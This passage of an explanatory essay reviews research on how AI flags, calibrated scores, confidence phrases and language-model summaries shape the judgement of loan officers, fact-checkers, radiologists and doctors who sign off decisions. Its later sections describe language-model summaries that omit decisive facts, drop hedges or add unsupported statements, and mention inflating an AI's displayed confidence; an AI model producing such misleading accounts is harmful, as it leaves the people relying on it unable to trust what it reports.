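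The mixing can also do harm. A more pessimistic officer, who puts the chance of repayment at 17% (1 to 5), would approve an applicant with a visible score of 90%, since 1 to 5 times 9 to 1 is 9 to 5. With the flag, the odds are 4 to 5, so this officer refuses. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a designer knew a biased officer's own estimate for a case, some flag would always do better than the full score. A designer normally doesn't know it, so the net effect depends on how many officers resemble the first one and how many the second.

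In the experiment, the first kind of error was more common. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked participants for their own estimate of repayment, usually before showing them the AI's result, to work out how much weight participants gave to each. The specialists gave their own estimates far more weight than they should have. With the 50% flag, they generally followed the AI when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and followed their own estimate outside that range. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

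The specialists should have given their own reading no weight. The model had every detail they saw and more, and adding their estimates to its score did not help predict who would repay. Always following the 50% flag would have given the right answer 82% of the time. Specialists shown that flag were right 74% of the time, so it closed about a third of the gap between accuracy in the probability condition and that 82%.

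People also differed widely in how they used the AI. Men and women did about equally well without it, but the 50% flag raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each person's past decisions to estimate which of the three thresholds would suit them best. Their model assigned 45% of the specialists a threshold other than 50% and predicted a further gain of 2.5 points. They had not yet tested that prediction on new decisions.

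### Three levels that matched the full score

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a different conclusion about detail. Their participants, broadly representative of US adults, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants could search the web and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements.

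Agarwal and colleagues (latest version August 2026) wanted to find the best way to report the AI's result without testing every possible display. So they measured one curve, *V*(*x*), which is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of *x* that it is true. In July 2024 they estimated the curve from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements with the exact probability on screen.

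The shape of the curve determines how much detail to show. Suppose the AI rates one statement 24% likely to be true and another 81%. On the estimated curve, people get the first kind right 73% of the time and the second 79%, an average of 76%. If the display pooled the two and showed only their average, 52.5%, accuracy would fall to about 63%, because people do worst when the AI's rating is near 50%. Pooling never helps when the curve is *convex*, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl, so a straight line between any two points on it lies on or above the curve. The estimated *V* was approximately convex, so the best policy for any case left to a person is to show the exact probability.

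Convexity isn't guaranteed, because a vaguer display could produce higher accuracy if near-certain figures made people stop looking for evidence. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a less precise AI led to better results. In their own study, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants also put in less effort when the AI was certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement than when it was at 50%, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

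Showing an average loses very little where the curve is almost straight, and more where it bends sharply. Three nearly straight pieces fit the estimated curve well, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that three levels would do about as well as the full range. In September 2024 they tested the three-level policy and four others on new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

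| Who decides, and what the person sees | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Person decides everything, no AI result | 68.9% |
| Person decides everything, exact probability | 72.3% |
| Person decides everything, one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest with no AI result | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest with the exact probability | 74.9% |

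The three-level display and the exact probability produced statistically indistinguishable results. Agarwal and colleagues call the three-level version "Stoplight" and suggest that a designer could label its levels red, yellow and green. Their participants, however, saw percentages instead of colours: 24%, 57% or 81%, each the average for its band. The researchers chose this format to keep the effects of wording and colour out of the comparison. If a display used colours without numbers, people would have to guess what yellow means, and the experiment doesn't show how well they would guess.

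The last two rows of the table are more awkward for anyone who signs. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who saw its exact probability and made every decision themselves. People did better than the AI on uncertain cases (62% correct when its probability was 50%) and worse on cases where the AI was confident. The best policy therefore let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those remaining cases added only 0.2 points, well within chance, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases people should see.

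Participants went wrong on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. The researchers estimate that weighing their own information and the AI's perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting overconfidence alone would have accounted for 1.7 of those points, and correcting the tendency to underrate the AI for 0.1. Telling such people how good the AI is would therefore leave most of the problem uncorrected.

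Better models further reduce how much people add to accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues combined the 2024 curve with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on a sample of the same statements. With web access, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Predicted accuracy was 83.0% if people saw its probabilities and made every decision. The best division of labour still sent people 14% of the statements, but raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. These figures assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, which the study did not test.

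### Why the two results differ

In the fact-checking study, people had something to add because they could look things up and the AI could not. Their unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), controlling for whether the statement was true. In the loan study, by contrast, the specialists saw only a subset of the model's input.

When the loan officer says 25% and the AI says 70%, the right figure depends on the source of the officer's doubt. If the doubt comes from the same application, it carries no further weight and the right figure is 70%. If it comes from an interview with the applicant, and the interview is evidence independent of the AI's data, the officer should multiply the odds, which gives 44%, and refuse the loan. A flag that nudges the officer into approving would correct an error in the first case and cause one in the second.

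Agarwal and colleagues also worked out which display would be best if the designer only wanted people to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. It was a two-way flag, as in the loan study. When the AI has all the information the person has, following it gives the person the best chance of being right, so the flag is also the best display for accuracy. But a person with independent evidence may do better by overruling the AI, and needs to know the AI's confidence level to decide whether that evidence outweighs its result.

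The overlap also affects whether *V* is a usable measure. Agarwal and colleagues assume that accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys, not on how the designer arrived at the message. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this assumption fails when the person's information and the AI's overlap heavily, because someone who has seen the same evidence as the AI may be able to tell which of two pooled cases they have. So a hospital or bank could not safely apply the convexity result to a tool that reads the same file as its staff.

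This explanation fits both results, but neither study varied the overlap alone. One used professionals and the other used the public. The loan flags also began with "Yes" or "No", which people may have taken as advice, while the fact-checkers saw only numbers. This wording can't fully explain the result, because the flags at 30% and 70% used it too and did not help. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a two-way flag on their participants. Dreyfuss and Hoong wrote in July 2025 that they were running further experiments in which people hold private information, such as interviews, which would be a fairer test.

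Many signing professionals fall between the two cases. A radiologist has the same scan as the software but may also have spoken to the referring doctor, and the engineer has walked around the vessel. For them, the advantage of a score over a flag depends on how useful those extra facts are, which can vary each time.

### When a calibrated score misleads

A person with extra information should want the score, but even a calibrated score can mislead them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, start from experiments in which people had trouble using confidence scores and sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated ones. The paper attributes part of this trouble to the scores themselves.

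A calibrated score is right on average over all the cases that receive it, but it may not be right for the cases that a particular person would single out. Suppose the weld software is perfectly calibrated and gives 100 welds a 30% chance of a crack and another 100 a 60% chance, so 30 of the first group and 60 of the second are cracked. The engineer knows which welds were damp when the contractor scanned them, but the software doesn't. In this invented case, surface moisture raises the score by producing harmless echoes, while water inside a real crack lowers the score by weakening the crack's echo.

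| | Score 30% | Score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dry welds | 6 of 60 cracked (10%) | 40 of 50 cracked (80%) |
| Damp welds | 24 of 40 cracked (60%) | 20 of 50 cracked (40%) |
| All welds | 30 of 100 cracked | 60 of 100 cracked |

The engineer worries more about damp welds, with good reason, since 49% of them are cracked, compared with 42% of the dry ones. Suppose a repair is worthwhile when the chance of a crack is above 50%. A sensible engineer will be readier to repair a weld when its score is higher or when they are more worried about it. But for damp welds, a higher score means a *lower* chance of a crack. An engineer who repairs damp welds with a score of 30% will surely also repair those with a score of 60%, most of which are sound.

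The best rule that respects both the score and the engineer's worry is to repair everything except dry welds scored 30%. It gets 138 of the 200 welds right. The best possible rule gets 148 right, but it leaves the higher-scored damp welds unrepaired, which looks perverse. Nobody would find that rule without keeping a record of how each combination of score and dampness turned out.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk, yet every sensible rule for combining them is worse than the best possible rule. They also give a condition that avoids the problem, which they call *human alignment*. Roughly, the true risk must never fall when either the score or the person's confidence rises and the other does not fall. When this holds, some sensible rule is the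 best possible one, or close to it if the condition holds only approximately.

One way to achieve human alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the weld example, the engineer would first record whether a weld looks worrying. The software would then show 10% or 80% for the dry welds and 60% or 40% for the damp ones, and the engineer could repair whatever was above 50%. The drawback is that the engineer must give an opinion on every weld before seeing the result, and the developer must collect enough of these opinions to calibrate against. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks with real human decisions, and their results suggest that people decide better when confidence values are aligned in this way.

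A hospital could therefore confirm that a vendor's score is calibrated for its own patients and still give its doctors a misleading number. It would also have to check the score separately among the patients its doctors were worried about and those they were not.

### Confident words

Often the display shows only a phrase such as "high confidence" instead of a probability. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own answers. The AI was a script the researchers had written, and it was right on exactly half of the puzzles.

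Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They call a single answer well calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. By the ordinary definition, no single answer can be miscalibrated, since a calibrated system that reports 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten.

On the eight puzzles where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its answer. On the seven where it did not match, accuracy rose by 2 points. Participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one more often when its confidence was high than when it was low. When the AI was right but its confidence was low, participants who had first answered wrongly mostly rejected its advice. The study measured responses to correct advice after a wrong first answer with an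 index, on which a value above 1 means more rejections than acceptances. The index was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and about 6 when it was low.

Most of this follows from people's habit of accepting confident advice and discounting hesitant advice. The habit helps only when confidence matches correctness, and it makes people more likely to follow a system that is confidently wrong. Participants rated the AI as slightly more useful on the puzzles where its confidence matched its correctness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), so they may have had some sense of when it matched. The level of confidence affected the ratings more (2.48 when it was high and 1.87 when it was low). Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from differences between the puzzles. Logic puzzles are also very different from a case file that a professional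 has been trained to read.

If people discount a moderate figure too heavily, a designer might be tempted to exaggerate it. Fregosi and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating the AI's confidence improved people's decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also considered exaggeration, but warn that the benefit may fade once people learn that the figures are inflated. A professional who has to answer for the result could also object that the number on the screen would be false. The 50% flag in the loan study gave marginal cases a similar push, but the information it provided to the specialists was true.

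### Better decisions and checked results

If accuracy is the only concern, a flag is a good choice when the software already has all of the signer's evidence, the signer tends to give their own reading too much weight, and everyone concerned agrees on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. The flag's threshold must also reflect that judgement. If the signer has independent evidence, a score is safer, provided it is calibrated for the cases the signer would treat differently. A few levels may then work nearly as well as an exact figure, at least when each level comes with its own probability.

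The person who signs is supposed to vouch for the individual case, though, and higher accuracy doesn't establish that they have. The loan specialists improved with the 50% flag because they deferred to the AI more often, and they would have improved further by always deferring. They did not get better at spotting the applications it had misjudged, and could not have, because they saw nothing in the applications that the AI had missed. A bank could correctly report that its new display had made signed decisions more accurate, even though the people signing them had become less of a check on the software.

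A score doesn't let the engineer judge weld 114 either, since it is still a conclusion without its evidence. But seeing the 4% gives the engineer a reason to open that weld's scan before the scan of a weld scored at 0.1%. The fact-checkers used the AI's figures similarly, spending the most time on the statements where its confidence was lowest. This is efficient if confidence is low when the software is likely to be wrong. It fails when the software is confident but mistaken, because a reviewer who starts with the least certain cases will reach those mistakes last.

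An organisation could try to get both benefits by showing a flag for the decision and using the score to choose which cases the signer must open. Neither Dreyfuss and Hoong nor Agarwal and colleagues tested that combination. The closest evidence comes from Wiczorek and Manzey's study, in which people with graded alarms could check the raw data without falling behind on their other work.

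## How a displayed result changes expert judgement

An engineer who reads "accept" before opening the scan of weld 114 may examine it less carefully than one who has not seen the result, so opening the scan does not guarantee an independent check. Most experiments on how a displayed result changes an expert's judgement come from radiology, where researchers can track a radiologist's eye movements and often know from later records whether the patient had the disease.

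### Acting on a flag and relaxing without one

In the early 2000s Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two responses to an alarm system. *Compliance* is acting on a warning, as when an engineer orders a repair because the software flagged a weld. *Reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense, is relaxing when no warning appears, as when an engineer leaves the other scans unopened because the software passed them.

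Complying with a flag makes sense when most flags are true, while relaxing about an unflagged case makes sense when few unflagged cases are positive. In the earlier batch of 1,000 welds with 20 cracks, 27% of the flagged welds were cracked, compared with only 2 of the 933 that the software passed. The engineer therefore has much better grounds for skipping an unflagged scan than for repairing a flagged weld without looking at it. With a lower threshold, the software would miss fewer cracks but raise more false alarms, so the engineer would have more reason to relax about unflagged welds and less reason to comply with flags.

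An overall agreement rate hides this difference. An engineer who accepted all 1,000 welds, flagged or not, would still agree with the software 93% of the time.

### Where readers look and when they stop

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied both responses using 758 old mammograms (breast X-rays), half from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, shared the work, with two reading each mammogram. If either flagged it, two of them discussed whether to recall the woman for further tests. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with a commercial AI system that scored each examination and marked suspicious areas.

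With the AI, the average time for both readings fell from 21 seconds to 13, or by 38%. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. (The paper gives these as a 7% decrease and a 28% increase, relative to the starting values.)

In their individual readings, the radiologists withdrew 168 flags after seeing the AI's result and added only six. Of the withdrawn flags, 111 were for healthy women and 57 were for women with cancer. After the joint discussions, the AI had led to 71 fewer needless recalls and 23 more missed cancers. The radiologists therefore did worse with the AI if missing one cancer is more harmful than recalling about three healthy women.

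The readers were much more likely to withdraw a flag when their own evidence for it was weak. Each withdrew about a quarter of the flags based on a single sign of cancer, but only 6% or 2%, depending on the reader, of those based on three or more. This is a sensible way to weigh someone else's opinion. They rarely withdrew a flag for calcifications (small calcium deposits), but they were usually wrong when they did: 12 of those 17 readings were of women with cancer.

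In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they made fewer and shorter fixations on those cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also examined the AI's false marks more quickly but still rejected most of them, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. A quick look was usually enough to dismiss a false mark but could miss a tumour that the AI had not marked.

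The readers' gaze did not change when the AI was right, which is puzzling because they could not know in advance when it was right. One possible explanation is that a healthy breast contains no tumour to overlook, so a more relaxed search shows up less in the measurements.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (*Radiology*, 2025) reported that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. But the same habit would explain the misses in Taib's study, where the cancers lay in the part of the image that the AI had given no reason to examine.

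AI does not always make people stop reading sooner. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading took 72 seconds with AI and 63 without it. They suspect the difference comes from how and when the display shows the AI's result.

### Following a wrong result

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond when the displayed result is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is and what to do about it. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

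| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 79.7% is accuracy when the AI suggestion was correct. The study did not measure accuracy without AI, a limitation noted by Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If these readers would have got half the cases right without AI, the harm and the help would each account for about 30 points.

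They also didn't accept every suggestion. Someone who did would have got 28 of the 40 test cases right, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40 cases, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones 71%. The inexperienced group accepted many wrong suggestions and also got several cases wrong by overriding correct ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) examines how a real program's errors affected radiologists. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, with and without the program, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). In half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless. Without the program, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that these spots were not aneurysms. When they saw the false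 marks, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

The program still helped the least experienced group, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though in so small a study the drop could be due to chance. All three groups read faster with the program, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Many readers assumed that the developer had tuned the program to miss very little and worried little about what it might have missed, which is reliance in Meyer's sense. But Kim and colleagues had selected the scans for their false marks, so they could not measure what harm that assumption might do.

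Written advice can mislead in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial later published in *NEJM AI*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

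The group whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, their accuracy on the altered cases must have been almost 29 points lower than the other group's. This gap may still understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

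In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the errors, but not whether untrained doctors would have made more.

Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The order also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. The engineer who receives "Weld 114: accept" before opening the scan also sees the recommendation first.

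### What changes outside the laboratory

These experiments contain far more errors than a good commercial tool would make, so the overall harm is smaller in practice. If each wrong result lowers accuracy by 30 points, wrong results lower overall accuracy by 9 points when they make up 30% of the total, but by only 0.9 points when they make up 3%. The benefit from the other 97% could easily outweigh that loss. But a reviewer may be more likely to accept any particular error in practice, because rarer errors give less reason for suspicion. To establish trust, Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions and Kim and colleagues with five correct examples, whereas a reliable tool would supply hundreds in a row.

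Experimenters also choose how obvious the errors are. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was badly wrong, junior trainees chose the right management in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. Senior trainees' performance barely changed (89.3%, down from 90.7%). In Dratsch's study, by contrast, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

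This is probably because the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the reasonable ones, and the written descriptions already listed what a reader would otherwise have had to find in an image. The senior trainees had solid evidence to check the AI against. An engineer looking at a noisy scan has much less, and the weld software makes most of its mistakes on noisy scans.

Ordinary output from a commercial system can have a modest influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees read mammograms without AI and reassessed them with it four weeks later. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, and their agreement with an expert panel improved slightly. But they could see their earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes.

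The frequency of disease in a test set also changes how people read. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), estimates that about 0.4% of women in North American screening have cancer. In the set that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, half did. The radiologists who had originally screened those women caught 61% of the cancers with 98% specificity, while the study's radiologists, without AI, caught 81% with 67% specificity. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that their readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to flag more, although the original radiologists also had biopsy histories and reported symptoms, which may account for part of the difference. The AI therefore led unusually suspicious readers to withdraw flags, and readers in ordinary screening would have far fewer doubtful flags to withdraw.

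There is less evidence from everyday practice, but people accept wrong results there too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. This is compatible with the large screening trials in which AI support increased cancer detection, because a tool can improve results overall and still make its own mistakes harder for the reader to catch.

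### Discounting a right result

Experts also make the opposite error. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

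Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on how professional radiologists combined AI predictions with their own evidence. They found that the predictions did not reliably improve diagnoses and, as Amin and colleagues note, made them worse in some conditions. Like the loan specialists, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also showed correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as independent.

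The two mistakes can partly cancel out. To see how, write the odds that a weld is cracked as logarithms, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. The correct combination is

log *O* = log *O*<sub>0</sub> + *h* + *a* − *c*,

where *O*<sub>0</sub> is the odds before anyone has looked, *h* is the weight of everything the engineer knows, *a* is the weight of everything the software used, and *c* is the weight of whatever they share. Correlation neglect leaves out the −*c*, so shared evidence counts twice. Underweighting the AI replaces *a* with a fraction of *a*.

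Suppose that 2% of welds are cracked, so the starting odds of a crack are 1 to 49, and that one weld shows three independent signs of trouble. A rust stain, which only the engineer has seen, doubles the odds. A thin spot, which only the software has measured, triples them. A strong echo in the scan, which the software has counted, multiplies them by ten. The table shows the estimated chance of a crack with and without the engineer also having noticed the echo.

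| | Engineer noticed the echo | Engineer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's own estimate | 29% | 4% |
| Software's score | 38% | 38% |
| Correct combination | 55% | 55% |
| Treating both as independent, with full weight | 92% | 55% |
| Giving the software a third of its weight | 56% | 11% |

An engineer who habitually gives the software a third of its proper weight gets the first case almost exactly right, because the discount happens to cancel the double-counting of the echo. The same habit produces a serious underestimate in the second case. Advising this engineer to trust the software more would correct the second estimate but make the first one wrong. No fixed weight suits both cases, and the software's score is 38% in each. The engineer would need to know whether the echo was already included in that score, which is one of the facts a condensed output leaves out.

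Amin and colleagues build a general model on this idea. The benefit of showing someone an AI result is its marginal value, *v*(*A* | *H*), minus a penalty for combining it badly. If the penalty is larger, the person decides better without the AI. What happens as the AI improves depends on the *overlap*, the share of its information that the person already has:

- With low overlap, even a person who double-counts does better with the AI than without it.
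- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them.
- With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and whichever of the two is more accurate should decide alone.

In all three cases, a sufficiently good AI does better alone than with a person who keeps making the same mistake. The model assumes that people neglect the overlap entirely. It compares arrangements only by the quality of the decisions, so it leaves out the value of having a person who can answer for those decisions.

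### Why experience on the job may not correct trust

In most of these studies, years of experience reading scans helped reviewers resist wrong results. They may learn much less from using a particular tool for years, because they seldom find out when it was wrong.

In the weld example, 2 of every 933 accepted welds are cracked. An engineer who certifies vessels with two hundred welds each will on average accept one cracked weld in every two or three vessels. The engineer learns of it only if the weld leaks or a later inspector opens it, perhaps years afterwards. To be 95% confident that the rate of cracks among accepted welds is below 0.2%, the engineer would have to check about 1,500 of them and find no cracks, which would take 250 hours at ten minutes per scan. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cracks in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls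 to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

The engineer gets feedback on false alarms but not on missed cracks. The engineer opens the flagged scans and finds within minutes that nearly three out of four are false alarms, but doesn't open the others, so the software seems to flag too much and miss nothing. The engineer would then learn to take flags less seriously and worry less about unflagged scans, whether or not the software's accuracy justifies it.

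Screening has the same problem on a longer timescale. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and 0.4% of the women have cancer, there are 20 cancers to find. The AI that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested caught 69% of cancers on its own, so it would miss about six of the 20. Some of those would go undetected for up to two years and might then be found at another clinic, and the radiologist might never connect them with the AI's result.

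Acting on a result can also hide whether it was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. Sánchez notes that the weaknesses of the first Epic sepsis model went unrecognised in routine use. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge from them how a model performs across a population. A hospital can assess this by pooling its records, including those of patients who had no alert.

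### Whether accountability helps

Professionals who sign already answer for their decisions, which might make them check more. Dratsch suggested this in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, but his experiment did not test it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in people working on a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance overlooked fewer of the problems that the automation had missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. In an earlier study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it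 more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

What a person is accountable for probably matters too. In the 2000 experiment, the accountability that helped was for getting the answer right. An engineer whose manager asks only whether the certificate went out on time is accountable for meeting the deadline, which discourages checking.

Legal accountability can push professionals to act on a result they doubt. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up the program's findings, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. A mark that a doctor dismissed stays on record and could count against them later, but a brief look at a scan with no flag leaves no comparable record. Liability might therefore make doctors more likely to follow up flags without making them more careful when there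 is no flag, though none of these studies measured that.

Sánchez reports a proposal that doctors record their reasons whether they accept or reject an AI recommendation. The fact that the system had produced the recommendation would not count as a reason. Under the same rule, the engineer would need a reason to accept weld 114 other than the word "accept", such as what the scan showed.

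## What a written summary leaves out, adds or overstates

A written summary can give a reason, which a flag can't. Instead of "Weld 114: accept", the engineer might read that the scan found one shallow flaw within the permitted depth, a reason they could put on record when signing. But the engineer then depends on the person or AI that wrote the summary to have picked the right facts and worded them accurately.

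### From record to summary

Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, increasingly write these summaries. The software gives the model the record and an instruction, such as to summarise it in two sentences. The model then produces the summary one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the record, the instruction and the words so far, and it usually picks one of the more likely ones. Unless a developer adds a separate check, nothing compares the finished summary with the record.

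Errors can enter a summary when the model selects a few facts and drops the rest, when it rewords the facts it keeps, or when it adds text that is typical of such summaries but has no basis in the record. The hypothetical examples below show how each can affect a weld report.

| Where the error enters | Error | In the record | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Omission | The scan missed half the seam | Nothing |
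| Rewording | Lost hedge | "Possible lack of fusion" | "Lack of fusion" |
| Rewording | Widened claim | "No cracks in the 40 welds sampled" | "The welds have no cracks" |
| Rewording | Wrongly expanded abbreviation | "PT clear" (a dye test for surface cracks, called penetrant testing) | "Passed its pressure test" |
| Generation | Unsupported addition | Nothing | "The contractor rescanned the seam" |

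Some errors arise before the model starts summarizing. An *AI scribe*, which drafts a doctor's note from the audio of a medical consultation, first transcribes the speech. If it transcribes the name of a drug incorrectly, even a perfect summary of the transcript will contain the wrong drug.

### A true summary that reverses the decision

Suppose the contractor's note on weld 114 reads:

> Weld 114 joins the outlet nozzle to the vessel shell. The ultrasonic scan found one flaw, 2 mm deep, which is within the 3 mm limit for this weld. The probe lost contact along the lower half of the seam, and nobody has rescanned that half. Last year's repair to the seam shows no sign of leaking.

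A model condenses it to two sentences:

> The ultrasonic scan of weld 114 found one flaw, 2 mm deep, which is within the 3 mm limit. Last year's repair to the seam shows no sign of leaking.

Both sentences are true, but an engineer who read only the summary would accept the weld, while one who read the note would first have the lower half rescanned.

Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on what the reader is deciding. The same two sentences would have been enough for a manager who only wanted to know whether last year's repair had held. The model can write for a particular reader only if the instruction specifies who that is.

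Suppose the model had added a third sentence, "The contractor rescanned the lower half and found nothing." An engineer who looked for the rescan in the note would find that it never happened. The engineer can catch unsupported additions by checking each statement in the summary against the record. This may mean searching the whole record, but the engineer knows what to search for, and a word search or a link to the source can help.

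The same check would not reveal the omission, which the engineer could find only by reading the note in full. The engineer would look up the flaw, the limit and the repair, find all three in the note, and become more confident in a misleading summary.

A claim that a summary makes broader than its source is easier to find than an omission, but it is also easy to excuse. An engineer who checks "The welds have no cracks" against the source will find a sentence about welds without cracks, and then has to notice that it covered only a sample of 40.

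### Error rates in consultation notes

Measuring omissions takes many hours of expert reading. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors for this work. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. The researchers ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, most with a different instruction or procedure.

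Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note. They also checked each sentence of the transcript and marked any clinically relevant ones missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Unsupported statements ("hallucinations") | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
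| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
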